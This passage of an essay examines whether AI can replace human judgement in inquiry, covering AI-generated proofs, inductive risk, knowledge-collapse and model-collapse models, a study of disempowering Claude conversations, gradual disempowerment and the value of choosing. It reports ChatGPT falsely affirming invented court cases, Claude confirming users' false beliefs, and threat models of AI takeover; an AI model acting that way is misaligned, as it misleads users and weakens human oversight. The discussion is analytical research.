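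Experts had already done this for the Riemann hypothesis when they vetted its statement in Mathlib. In both cases, human judgement connected a string of symbols to a question people had asked. A superintelligence could probably learn to make the connection by reading what physicists have written. It would still be matching its theorem to a meaning people had given the question, though they could have done so long ago.

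Other results are closer to Humphreys's automated scenario. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of results, after its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), about half had not been verified by anyone. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. Machines have also started to do the reviewing. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that, without using a formal checker, found significant mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. This could continue with nobody reading the work, and mathematics would still accumulate correct theorems. N1 would hold, because something would be proposing, testing and correcting, but N2 would hold only for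 people's own knowledge and understanding.

People who stayed involved would also have to be careful about what a check had shown. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI had released a written proof and a Lean proof, and the paper shows that the two use different arguments. Someone who read the written proof because the theorem had been checked in Lean would have been studying an unchecked argument.

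### How sure is sure enough

Outside mathematics, evidence rarely makes a hypothesis certain, so someone has to decide when it is strong enough. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

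Suppose that wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs nine times as much as wrongly rejecting it, and let p be the probability that it is true. Accepting it has an expected cost of 9(1 − p), and rejecting it has an expected cost of p. Accepting is better when

9(1 − p) < p, or p > 0.9.

At 85 per cent, accepting has an expected loss of 1.35 and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.85. The threshold for accepting would be 50 per cent if the two mistakes were equally bad, and 99 per cent if wrongly accepting were 99 times worse than wrongly rejecting. The evidence alone can't determine which threshold is right.

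Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists don't have to accept a hypothesis, because they can report its probability and let other people decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 85 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 85 per cent. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) added that value judgements come in much earlier. In her main example, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours caused by dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Somebody has to decide whether to count a borderline slide as a tumour and risk a false alarm, or not count it and risk missing a danger.

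### Whether an AI could set the costs and choose the questions

Once an AI is told how bad each kind of mistake would be, it can calculate how sure we should be before acting. Whether it could discover how bad the mistakes are for itself depends partly on which theory of value is right. A realist can hope that it would, but otherwise the judgement has to come from people, who differ. Someone dying of a disease might consider taking a useless drug only twice as bad as missing a good one, and would accept a drug that was 67 per cent likely to work. A healthy person who wanted the drug for mild headaches might insist on 99 per cent.

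Jeffrey's arrangement would suit both patients, because the AI could announce the probability and each could apply their own threshold. But Douglas's slides are a problem for this arrangement, because an AI that reads a million slides makes many borderline calls, and each one favours one kind of mistake over the other. When the AI announces 85 per cent, it has already settled part of what the patients thought they were deciding. It could repeat the analysis with the borderline slides counted the other way and report both figures, though people would have to know to ask for this.

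The Yang–Mills team held back OpenAI's material while checking it, which lowered the risk of spreading a false claim but kept other researchers waiting. The team still thinks a short delay is valuable, but it concluded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and that physicists should decide the policy through open discussion. Until they do, the team is releasing everything immediately. The same reasoning would count against letting an AI set the standard of evidence for its own results.

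An AI that chooses questions for people would also have to take into account whether they want the answers or the benefits of working on the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down matters little to weather forecasters, whose methods already work well. Mathematicians value the problem largely because working on it produces new ideas, so an AI-generated solution could settle it and spoil it as a source of further progress.

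So far, people still mostly choose the problems AI works on, although the results can surprise them. Earlier in 2026, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it produced a different new result, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Chai and Railton find nothing in the idea of agency that requires others to set an agent's goals, so a future AI could presumably pick its own problems. It might then neglect many questions people want answered while learning a great deal that no one had wondered about.

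### Whether an optimiser can answer to norms

All this assumes that an AI can genuinely participate in inquiry. Two papers take nearly opposite views. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* separates two senses of *epistemic agency*, the capacity to change knowledge on purpose. An agent in the narrow sense reflects on and revises its own beliefs, while an agent in the broad sense adds to what a community knows or changes how the community weighs evidence. The paper leaves open whether AI systems have the narrow kind and bases its definition on the broad kind, because their effects are what matter for safety.

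That makes sense for its purpose, and PSI's system would seem to qualify. The paper foresees such agents working well beyond science, for example as archivists that decide which records stay easy to find. It recommends that the agents be competent, open to being proved wrong and honest about their sources, and that society keep "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own abilities. But a definition based on effects can't show whether a machine ever judges anything in Boyle's or Hieronymi's sense.

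*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that current language models can't answer to norms, such as the norm against asserting things without evidence. To do so, a system must treat some limits as absolute, so that no benefit can outweigh them, and must stop when it is about to cross one. Sarma gives the example of a pilot in a storm whose instruments show conflicting readings. The autopilot goes on calculating the best course from these meaningless readings, but the pilot stops relying on them. Developers train language models by combining accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score and adjusting the model to raise it. Sarma concludes that a large enough gain in one of these can therefore outweigh a loss in any other, so the model can't have absolute limits. This can go wrong, as it did in 2023 when lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it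 had cited were real and it replied that they were, although it had made them up.

Training does raise a model's score, but this doesn't show that the trained model lacks absolute limits, because it need not be calculating that score when it answers. Evolution selected our ancestors by a single measure, reproductive success, yet some of their descendants would refuse to betray a friend whatever they were offered. Researchers have to examine a trained model to find out whether it has absolute limits.

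Engineers can also add such limits from outside. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, however elegant, so an AI that may announce only results Lean accepts can't sacrifice validity to win praise. Sarma would answer that Lean follows rules, while norms also cover situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. The Yang–Mills case supports this, because OpenAI's first formal theorem obeyed all of Lean's rules but was still the wrong theorem, and noticing that took people who knew what the theory was supposed to be.

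Sarma also worries that professionals who check AI output under pressure will start ticking boxes themselves, and experiments could partly settle whether they do. But the paper's two conditions apply to anything, whether biology, engineering or an institution produced it. Even if no system trained like today's language models could meet them, a machine built on other principles might, and Sarma's argument would then give it the same standing as a human judge.

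## Evidence on what happens when people leave judgement to AI

People already leave some of their judgements to AI. If N2 is right, this should harm knowledge that depends on the people concerned choosing, testing and judging for themselves. Economists have modelled how this could happen across a whole society, and researchers have looked for signs of it in scientific papers and in conversations with chatbots.

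### What one person's learning does for others

The most detailed model, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, divides what people need to know into two parts. To choose a career well, Ana needs general knowledge, such as what doctors do all day, and knowledge of her own situation, such as how she copes with night shifts. In the simplest version of the model, she succeeds only if she is close to the truth about both, so excellent advice about her temperament won't help if she is wrong about what medicine is like.

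Each generation in the model goes through the same steps:

1. People decide how much effort to put into learning.
2. Their effort teaches them about their own situations, which is why they make it. As a by-product, it adds a little to what everyone knows. If Ana describes her summer on the ward online, later applicants can learn from it.
3. The community pools these by-products, and the next generation inherits them.
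4. The world changes, so part of this shared knowledge goes out of date.

Ana's contribution to shared knowledge is tiny, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to learn. This matters more once an AI can give everyone accurate advice about their own situations. People then have less reason to learn, so they sensibly make less effort and contribute less. The next generation inherits less general knowledge. This makes its own effort less rewarding too, because understanding your own situation is worth less if you are probably wrong about everything else, and so it contributes even less.

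Let X measure how precise shared knowledge is, e how much effort people make, s how much their effort adds to shared knowledge, and d how much the world changes. The next generation inherits

X′ = 1 / (d + 1/(X + s·e)).

The table applies the model to three societies. (It sets d at 1, s at 10 and the cost of effort at half its square. Before learning anything, people know their own situations with a precision of 1. The moderate AI adds 1 to this and the very accurate AI adds 3.)

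| | Right about general facts, in the long run | Right about their own situation, in the long run | Right about both, when the AI arrives | Right about both, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 71% | 41% | 41% |
| Moderate AI | 52% | 85% | 49% | 44% |
| Very accurate AI | 40% | 95% | 56% | 38% |

The very accurate AI raises people's chance of success from 41 to 56 per cent at first. But in the long run people cut their effort by about nine-tenths, and their chance of success falls below what it was without AI. The moderate AI helps less at first but more in the long run. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, long-run welfare peaks at some finite level of accuracy and falls beyond it.

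### When shared knowledge could disappear

In these examples, shared knowledge shrinks to a lower level and stays there. It could disappear if the *elasticity* of effort is above 4. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent. Suppose shared knowledge is already scarce and then halves. Less of it goes out of date, so people need only about a quarter as much effort to maintain it. If the elasticity is 2, they halve their effort, so as knowledge shrinks, their effort eventually exceeds what is needed and knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little to stop knowledge from shrinking further.

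Above the critical value, a society can keep its shared knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. Once the AI's advice is accurate enough, every society loses its shared knowledge. The paper suggests that a regulator could deliberately make the AI's advice less accurate, if necessary after a period with no advice so that people can rebuild what they know. Better ways of sharing what people learn would help in every version of the model.

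*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity. If it were above 4, a 10 per cent cut in the reward for learning would reduce effort by more than a third. That is believable for someone deciding whether to read up on mortgages, but less so for doctors, who must complete years of training whatever the AI can do. The same critique considers the proposed remedy politically infeasible, and a government does seem unlikely to order a medical AI to give patients vaguer advice. It also objects that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. AI has already produced some in mathematics.

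Some evidence supports the first part of the mechanism. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has fallen by 25 per cent, and research attributes the drop in activity to people asking AI instead. People also read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. But this doesn't show that programmers now know less, because many of the missing questions may have been ones already answered on the site.

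Even if the model is right, it supports only part of N2. In the model, people as a group have to keep learning because they are the only source of general knowledge. But one person's contribution is too small to matter, so Ana could hand her own decision to the AI without making shared knowledge worse.

### Looking only where it is cheap to look

People could also keep looking for information, but in fewer places. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people who repeatedly choose between traditional research, a cheaper AI and doing nothing. The simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Traditional research can find ideas anywhere under the curve, but the AI returns only those near the middle. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent finds.

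After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 if the AI cost as much as traditional research, 0.22 if it was 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 if it was half the price. Knowledge kept narrowing only when each generation assumed that what it inherited was all there was to know. People who quickly noticed the value of rare ideas lost less knowledge, because they were willing to pay more to find those ideas.

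Peterson's result depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. When it omitted only the rarest ideas, it did very little damage. An AI better than a library at finding obscure ideas would presumably broaden public knowledge.

An older puzzle, *Rogers' paradox*, suggests what people would have to do to avoid such losses. Suppose learning something for yourself brings a benefit of 10 but takes effort equal to 4, for a net gain of 6. Copying somebody else's answer takes no effort, but the answer may be out of date. Copying brings a larger net gain at first, so it spreads. As fewer people find things out for themselves, more of the answers are out of date, until copying also brings an average gain of only 6. Everyone is then no better off than if nobody had copied.

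*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that Collins and colleagues found the same paradox in a simulation with an AI that tracked the population's average. The paradox disappeared when people could learn for themselves after an answer copied from the AI failed. In the example, someone who did this would gain 10 when the copied answer worked and 6 when it didn't. This suggests that people can leave most of their judging to AI if they notice when it fails and can still do the work themselves. Collins and colleagues also studied how relying on AI can erode people's ability to do that work.

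What people learn from AI also depends on how it is designed. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model systems that combine information on people's behalf. In their model, when such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Specialised systems trained on local or topic-specific data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

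### Scientists who use AI

Scientific papers provide data on whether AI narrows what people look at. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI methods, based on titles and abstracts, and checked its classifications against human experts' judgements. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

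Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But teams that used AI had fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 on teams that didn't.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measuring how far samples of papers spread. The AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less than the others, and the difference appeared in all six sciences. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22 per cent less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The most likely reason for the narrower range is that AI works best where there is plenty of data, so it draws researchers to those subjects.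 A subject's popularity and funding explained almost none of the pattern.

These figures compare papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so they don't show that science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics than it would have without AI. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to everything else, the total range could have grown. Most of the papers also used methods older than today's language models, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel and more highly cited, though the results varied widely with how scientists used it. The two findings can both be true, because each paper can contain something new even if the papers together cover a narrow range of topics.

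The scientists in these studies still chose their own subjects, so the studies are better evidence of how a tool can shift many people's choices in the same direction than of what happens when people stop choosing.

### What people ask Claude to decide

Some chatbot users stop making their own choices. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They considered a conversation disempowering to the extent that it left people with false beliefs, value judgements not authentically their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Doctors have this potential too, because patients depend on them for treatment and for an understanding of their own health, but it does harm only if the doctor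 acts against the patient's interests.

One AI model filtered out conversations where the issue didn't arise, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) were rated as having severe potential for false beliefs. In these, Claude might, for example, confirm someone's belief that the government was following them. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

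The researchers also looked for signs that something had actually gone wrong. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, or about one in 5,500, they had done something that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Those who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, and users rated these conversations above average. This weakens the idea that people can safely rely on AI as long as they override it when it fails, because some will not notice the failure.

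The true rates could be higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The study examined each conversation separately and covered only one company's chatbot. It also can't show whether the same people would have decided better without Claude. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users or in who leaves ratings.

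The study is weaker evidence for N2 than it may appear, because the researchers already assume something similar in their definitions. They hold that each person has to discover their own values, so they treat leaving a moral judgement to Claude as risky, however good its answer may be. (They worry less about skills. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has not been disempowered.) The regretted messages are better evidence, because in those cases the users themselves thought they should have decided.

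### AI trained on what AI has written

People's judgements are also training material for AI, which seems to give the necessity view another argument. If AI gets worse without fresh human input, people will always have something to contribute. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues published evidence in *Nature* that it does get worse. They trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, and found that quality fell from one to the next, which researchers call *model collapse*. Peterson reproduces an example from an earlier version of the work, in which a small language model continued a passage about medieval church towers. The first model's text was about churches, though not very coherent. By the ninth generation of retraining, the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

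When AI models learn from text written by earlier models, rare ideas disappear first. Suppose one text in a hundred mentions an idea, and each new model learns from 100 texts by its predecessor. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) that none of those texts mentions the idea, and then no later model can recover it. If people write 20 of every 100 texts and still mention the idea in one text in a hundred, a lost idea has an 18 per cent chance of returning in each generation.

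Experiments that mix real and synthetic data have had varied results. Peterson cites research in which adding real data preserved the full range under some conditions. He also cites research in which a few synthetic images damaged an image model, which then recovered poorly. According to *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, synthetic text can make training more efficient when it supplements real text, often by rephrasing it, but training on synthetic text alone can make models worse. So model collapse mainly threatens developers who replace human data, and they can avoid much of it by keeping the human data they have.

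Finding new human data may get harder. *RAG Collapse* (2026) studies AI systems that look up documents before answering, and finds that their answers collapse when the systems wrote those documents themselves. It also describes a subtler problem. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for a list of the best films ever made and then write an article about them without further help. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, even though ChatGPT chose the films.

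AI needs much less human input where a machine can check its answers. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 proofs of a theorem, each with a 1 in 500 chance of being valid. There is an 86 per cent chance that at least one is valid, and a proof checker would find it. The next model could then learn from a proof that no person had written. Without a checker, the next model would have to learn from about two valid proofs mixed with about 998 invalid ones. AlphaZero could learn from its own games in the same way, because the rules determined who had won.

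AI therefore does not always need fresh human input. It needs some kind of test, as N1 implies, but in chess or mathematics a machine can do the testing. No machine can check a list of the best films this way, and the nearest thing to a test is how people respond to the films.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Even if shared knowledge survived, people could lose their influence over how others use it. *Who's in Charge?* discusses an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) about this process, which they call *gradual disempowerment*. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to treat people reasonably well, even when nobody in charge cares about them.

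Suppose AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, so most companies replace them. Governments then collect more of their revenue from AI businesses and less from wages, so they have less to lose if they neglect their citizens' education or ignore their votes. AI also produces much of the news and entertainment, which could make it harder for people to organise against these changes. As people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep it in the others. All this could happen without any AI disobeying its owners.

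*Who's in Charge?* suggests that, at an earlier stage, people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If they let the AI make most of the value judgements, important work could drift away from human values while people still officially did it.

The main objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts gradual disempowerment with an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup, which people might recognise only when it was too late to resist. It argues that people would understand gradual disempowerment better as it began, and that AI could help them deal with it. If everyone had an AI loyal to them, it could warn them when a proposed law would leave them powerless.

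This objection is strong as long as people still have votes, property and jobs that somebody needs them to do. But companies and governments would probably run most AI systems, and an AI that faithfully served its company would not necessarily warn the company's former employees. People might also lose bargaining power before the harm became obvious. The users who were pleased with conversations that had misled them are a small reason to doubt that people would notice in time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence. Upheaval on that scale might well slow that progress.

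### If the AI were a superintelligence

A superintelligence would remove several of the limits that these arguments rely on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* includes a version of its model in which AI itself adds to shared knowledge. Better personal advice still discourages people from learning, but shared knowledge can no longer fall to zero. With the values used in the table, the very accurate AI would restore shared knowledge to its original level if it added seven-eighths as much as people used to add. In the long run, people would then be right about both things 56 per cent of the time, with an eighth of their original effort. A superintelligence that ran its own experiments could presumably add far more. It could also look for the rare ideas that Peterson's AI missed, and test its own work before learning from it.

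The models therefore give little reason to think that shared knowledge of facts about the world would suffer if people left judgement to a superintelligence. Facts about people are different, because an AI can check its predictions about them only against how people actually respond, as with a simulated market. But Ana's reactions to being a doctor would be informative no matter who chose the career.

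Overriding the AI would also become less useful. People could still recognise a bad restaurant recommendation, but they might be unable to tell that a superintelligence's economic policy had failed, or to work out a better one.

Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, would become more likely as AI improved, unless the AI or the people who controlled it cared about everyone else. A superintelligence could do almost any job, including those of soldiers and police officers. Workers would then gain nothing by threatening to strike, and a government that got its revenue from AI companies could manage without its citizens' taxes.

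## What choosing is worth apart from its results

If a superintelligence did every job and ran its own experiments, human choices would affect fewer results. According to S3, a choice has value only through its results, so human choices would also lose most of their value. But people often care who made a choice as well as how it turned out.

### Three reasons to want a choice

In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon gives three reasons for wanting what happens to depend on your own choices. The first is *instrumental*. If you order from a menu yourself, you will probably get a meal you like. How much this matters depends on the alternatives. In an exotic restaurant, you might eat better if a friend who knew the food ordered for you.

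The second reason is *demonstrative*. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more likely to like one she chose herself. The present has a special meaning if it reflects his feelings, his memory of what she likes and his imagination. He also wants to choose the pictures on his walls, and feels more strongly about choosing his career and way of life.

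The third reason is *symbolic*. If people normally make a certain kind of choice for themselves unless they are incompetent, someone who loses that choice seems incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if he would enjoy it less, to avoid showing everyone how little he knows about food and wine.

For Ana, a better predictor removes most of the instrumental reason, as the friend who knows the food does, but it leaves most of the demonstrative reason. Scanlon's wife was always the better judge of what she would like, and people still choose presents for each other. An accurate forecast might even make Ana's choice more expressive. If she becomes a doctor after hearing that it will probably leave her 0.9 points less satisfied, she shows how much medicine matters to her. Without the forecast, she might have chosen medicine because she wrongly expected it to satisfy her more. But some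 kinds of help would weaken the demonstrative reason. A husband who buys the first item on an AI's list of presents shows less attention than one who has listened for hints all year.

The symbolic reason for valuing choice depends on what other people are allowed to choose. Ana could reasonably feel insulted if the AI picked her career but let her classmates pick their own. She would have less reason to feel insulted if it picked everyone's, just as few people are ashamed of being slower than a calculator. An AI that overrode only the people it judged to be poor choosers would be the most insulting, because it would publicly rank them below everyone else.

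Sometimes people would rather not choose. If a friend and a stranger are competing for a job, Scanlon might want the outcome not to depend on him, so that nobody takes it as a sign of what he thinks of their merits or how loyal he is. People may be glad to leave such decisions to a machine.

### Whether the chooser is part of the result

The demonstrative reason can be included in the arithmetic behind S2. Let c be what it is worth to Ana that her career is her own choice, on the same scale as the AI's forecasts. (This is separate from the pleasant feeling of having chosen, which the forecasts could already include.)

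| | The AI chooses | Ana chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6.9 | 6.9 + c |
| Engineering | 7.8 | 7.8 + c |

If c is more than 0.9, Ana does better by choosing medicine herself than by letting the AI make her an engineer. She would do even better by choosing engineering herself, so a good reason to let her choose is also a good reason to tell her the forecast before she decides.

A defender of the spectator view could reply that "Ana chose this" is one more result. That keeps S3 but makes S2 false, because the AI can't produce that result by choosing for her. The defender could instead count only results that would be the same whoever chose. That keeps S2 but makes S3 false whenever c is above zero. Either way, the argument works only if c is zero.

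Scanlon doesn't think choosing always has much value apart from its results. He thinks a law that restricts people's freedom for their own good is likely to seem justified when a bad choice would be very harmful, people are poor judges in the circumstances, the choice expresses little about them, and the mistake is so common that the law singles nobody out. He considers it a trivial loss when a fine or a buzzer pushes him to wear a seat belt, though he knows others mind a great deal. Compared with a superintelligence, everyone would be a poor judge of almost everything, but choosing a career would still express far more about a person than choosing whether to wear a seat belt.

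### What people will pay to decide

Economists have tried to measure something like c by finding out how much money people will give up to make a decision themselves. This is difficult because people may also want to decide in the hope of earning more. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated the two motives in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Participants could keep control of a project or hand it to a partner, and they stated the minimum effort they would require from the partner to hand it over. At that level of effort, the two options should be equally attractive. The experimenters later turned the possible earnings from each option into a lottery with no decision attached, and asked participants what each lottery was worth to them.

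Suppose a participant finds keeping control and giving it up equally attractive. Without the right to decide, the same participant values the lottery from keeping control at 100 and the lottery from giving it up at 117. The right to decide must therefore have been worth 17. On average, the gap was about 17 per cent.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used a simpler method with 1,422 people. Each person first made ten choices between lotteries, which the experimenters used to construct a pair that the person liked equally. Choosing between these two therefore brought no material benefit. The experimenters then measured how much the person would pay to choose instead of letting somebody else do it.

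On average, people paid 5 per cent of what the lotteries were worth to choose for themselves. But 27.1 per cent paid to have somebody else choose, giving up 9 per cent on average, and 19.1 per cent paid nothing. The other 53.8 per cent paid to choose, giving up 14 per cent on average. When a coin toss replaced the other person, the average payment fell by half, so people may pay partly to avoid having another person decide for them.

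People may object less to losing a decision when no other person gains it, which might make it easier to hand decisions to an AI. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), participants in hiring and forecasting tasks could let an AI or a human decide for them. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants, which also found more demand for delegating a moral decision to an AI than to a human.

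People's willingness to delegate also depends on what the AI is designed to do. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, from the Swiss institute TWI, describes an experiment with lotteries in which most people readily delegated to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings. Clearly fewer delegated to one that used their earlier choices to predict what they would choose, and dissatisfaction with its choices was not the main reason. Perhaps people are more willing to delegate a calculation than a matter of personal taste, though they may also have found the second algorithm harder to understand. If the first explanation is right, Ana might be less willing to use an AI designed to choose exactly what she would have chosen than one designed just to get her a good salary.

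*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents. Respondents who worried that automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted less of it automated. Many were happy for an AI to do most of the work as long as they stayed involved or had the final say. In an experiment on investments, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2026) found that the effort of thinking about a choice made people more willing to let someone else make it.

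All these studies measure what people want, which may differ from what is valuable. A subjectivist can treat payments to choose as evidence that choosing is good for the people who paid, but must then treat payments to avoid choosing as evidence that choosing is bad for more than a quarter of participants. A realist can say that either group is mistaken. Still, the studies show that many people want to choose for reasons other than better outcomes, so anyone who holds S3 has to say that all these people want something worthless.

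The premiums are also fairly small. If Ana were willing to give up 5 per cent of her predicted satisfaction as a doctor, she would give up about 0.35 points, much less than the 0.9 at stake. At 14 per cent, she would give up about 0.97, just enough. But picking between two equally attractive lotteries reveals almost nothing about a person, so Scanlon's account predicts that people would care much more about choosing a career. Freundt and colleagues also warn that the preference may depend heavily on the kind of choice.

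### Machines that live for us

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines an *experience machine* that could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You could plan a lifetime of such experiences, and once inside you would believe they were real. Nozick thinks most of us would refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If he is right, an AI that gave Ana a fake choice with a perfect feeling of control would still deprive her of much of what she wants.

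Some of the reluctance may come from a dislike of change. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the question, telling students they had been in such a machine all along and asking if they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. This makes the thought experiment weaker evidence than it first seems. People who had grown up with an AI that chose for them might be just as reluctant to give it up.

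Nozick's *result machine*, less famous than his experience machine, is closer to what an optimiser would do. It produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced. If that result is a novel, the novel really exists and nobody is deceived, but you didn't write it. Nozick finds such machines disturbing because they live our lives for us, when we may want to live them ourselves.

That is persuasive for a novel, but less so for work that other people depend on. Suppose Ana wants to become a doctor to save lives, and a result machine would save every patient she would have saved and ten more each year. Her patients would have good reason to prefer the machine. If she insisted on treating them herself, she would be putting her own wish to act above their lives. So S3 may be false about how Ana lives her own life but nearly right about choices that mainly affect others.

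### Mill on a plan of one's own

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use. Someone who chooses their own plan of life has to observe, foresee, decide and hold to the decision, while someone who lets the world choose it only needs to be able to imitate. Mill also thought that anyone with a tolerable amount of common sense and experience does best to arrange their life in their own way, not because that way is best in itself but "because it is his own mode".

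The first defence is about results, which an AI might achieve by other means. It could give Ana difficult practice decisions, as a gym gives office workers something heavy to lift, though she might take them less seriously if she knew that nothing depended on them. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) raises a modern version of Mill's concern by analysing how AI advice affects people's skill in a particular field and their capacity to form genuine values there. A medical student who always follows an AI might learn which treatment works without ever deciding how much pain is worth an extra month of life.

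Mill's second defence contradicts S3. He grants that someone could be steered onto a good path and kept out of harm without choosing it, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles and try court cases, and thinks exchanging men and women for them would be a considerable loss. His example shows that people matter for more than what they produce, but not how much of that further value depends on their choosing, because the machines replace people. If an AI chose Ana's career, she would still exist and could still love her friends and enjoy her work.

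### Achievement when a machine could do it at once

People may lose achievement. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as something a person brings about competently through a difficult process. A process is difficult if it takes intense effort, and the person acts competently if they understand well enough how their actions lead to the result. The product may be worthless. Someone who climbs a mountain and comes down has changed very little, but they have exercised will and reason.

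By this definition, a person can still achieve something even if an AI could do it in a second, because a faster method doesn't make the slow one any easier. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a post about Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, points out that people can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, and that everyone considers this cheating.

An AI that helps with a task threatens achievement more than one that could do the task but doesn't help. If an AI tells a climber where to put each hand and foot, the climb is still exhausting, but she no longer has to understand what she is doing, so less of her success comes from her own competence. An AI can also take away the achievement of being first. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician who later found a short proof would still achieve something remarkable, but would not be the first to prove it.

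The review describes another threat. Suppose a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they would be able to lift after a year, and was never wrong. The reviewer doubts that weightlifting would still be much of a sport. Perhaps two people with ideal genes would follow the perfect training plan, and one would lose after missing a session for their mother's funeral. But prediction would ruin weightlifting more for spectators, who would lose the suspense, than for weightlifters, because the winner would have put in just as much effort as if nobody had known the result.

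### Recipients of benefits

Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, worries that people might stop making such efforts. A *moral agent* can take responsibility for what it does. A *moral patient* can suffer harm or receive benefits, and others have duties towards it. Adults are both, but illness, childhood or circumstances can make someone act more like a patient. Danaher expects AI to make nearly everyone act this way, even if it treats them kindly. In the film *WALL-E*, well-meaning robots look after passengers on a spaceship, who have grown fat in motorised chairs.

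Losing one outlet for agency need not matter much. Someone who no longer drives can put the time into politics or painting. Danaher's concern is that AI may close several outlets at once:

- At work, machines replace people. A basic income would support them, but they would receive it instead of earning it.
- In government, an algorithm recommends refusing somebody's benefits, and an official who doesn't understand why approves the recommendation. The official still decides, but only as a rubber stamp.
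- In private life, people rely on assistants to find them partners and keep them fit, so they get less practice in judgement and perseverance.

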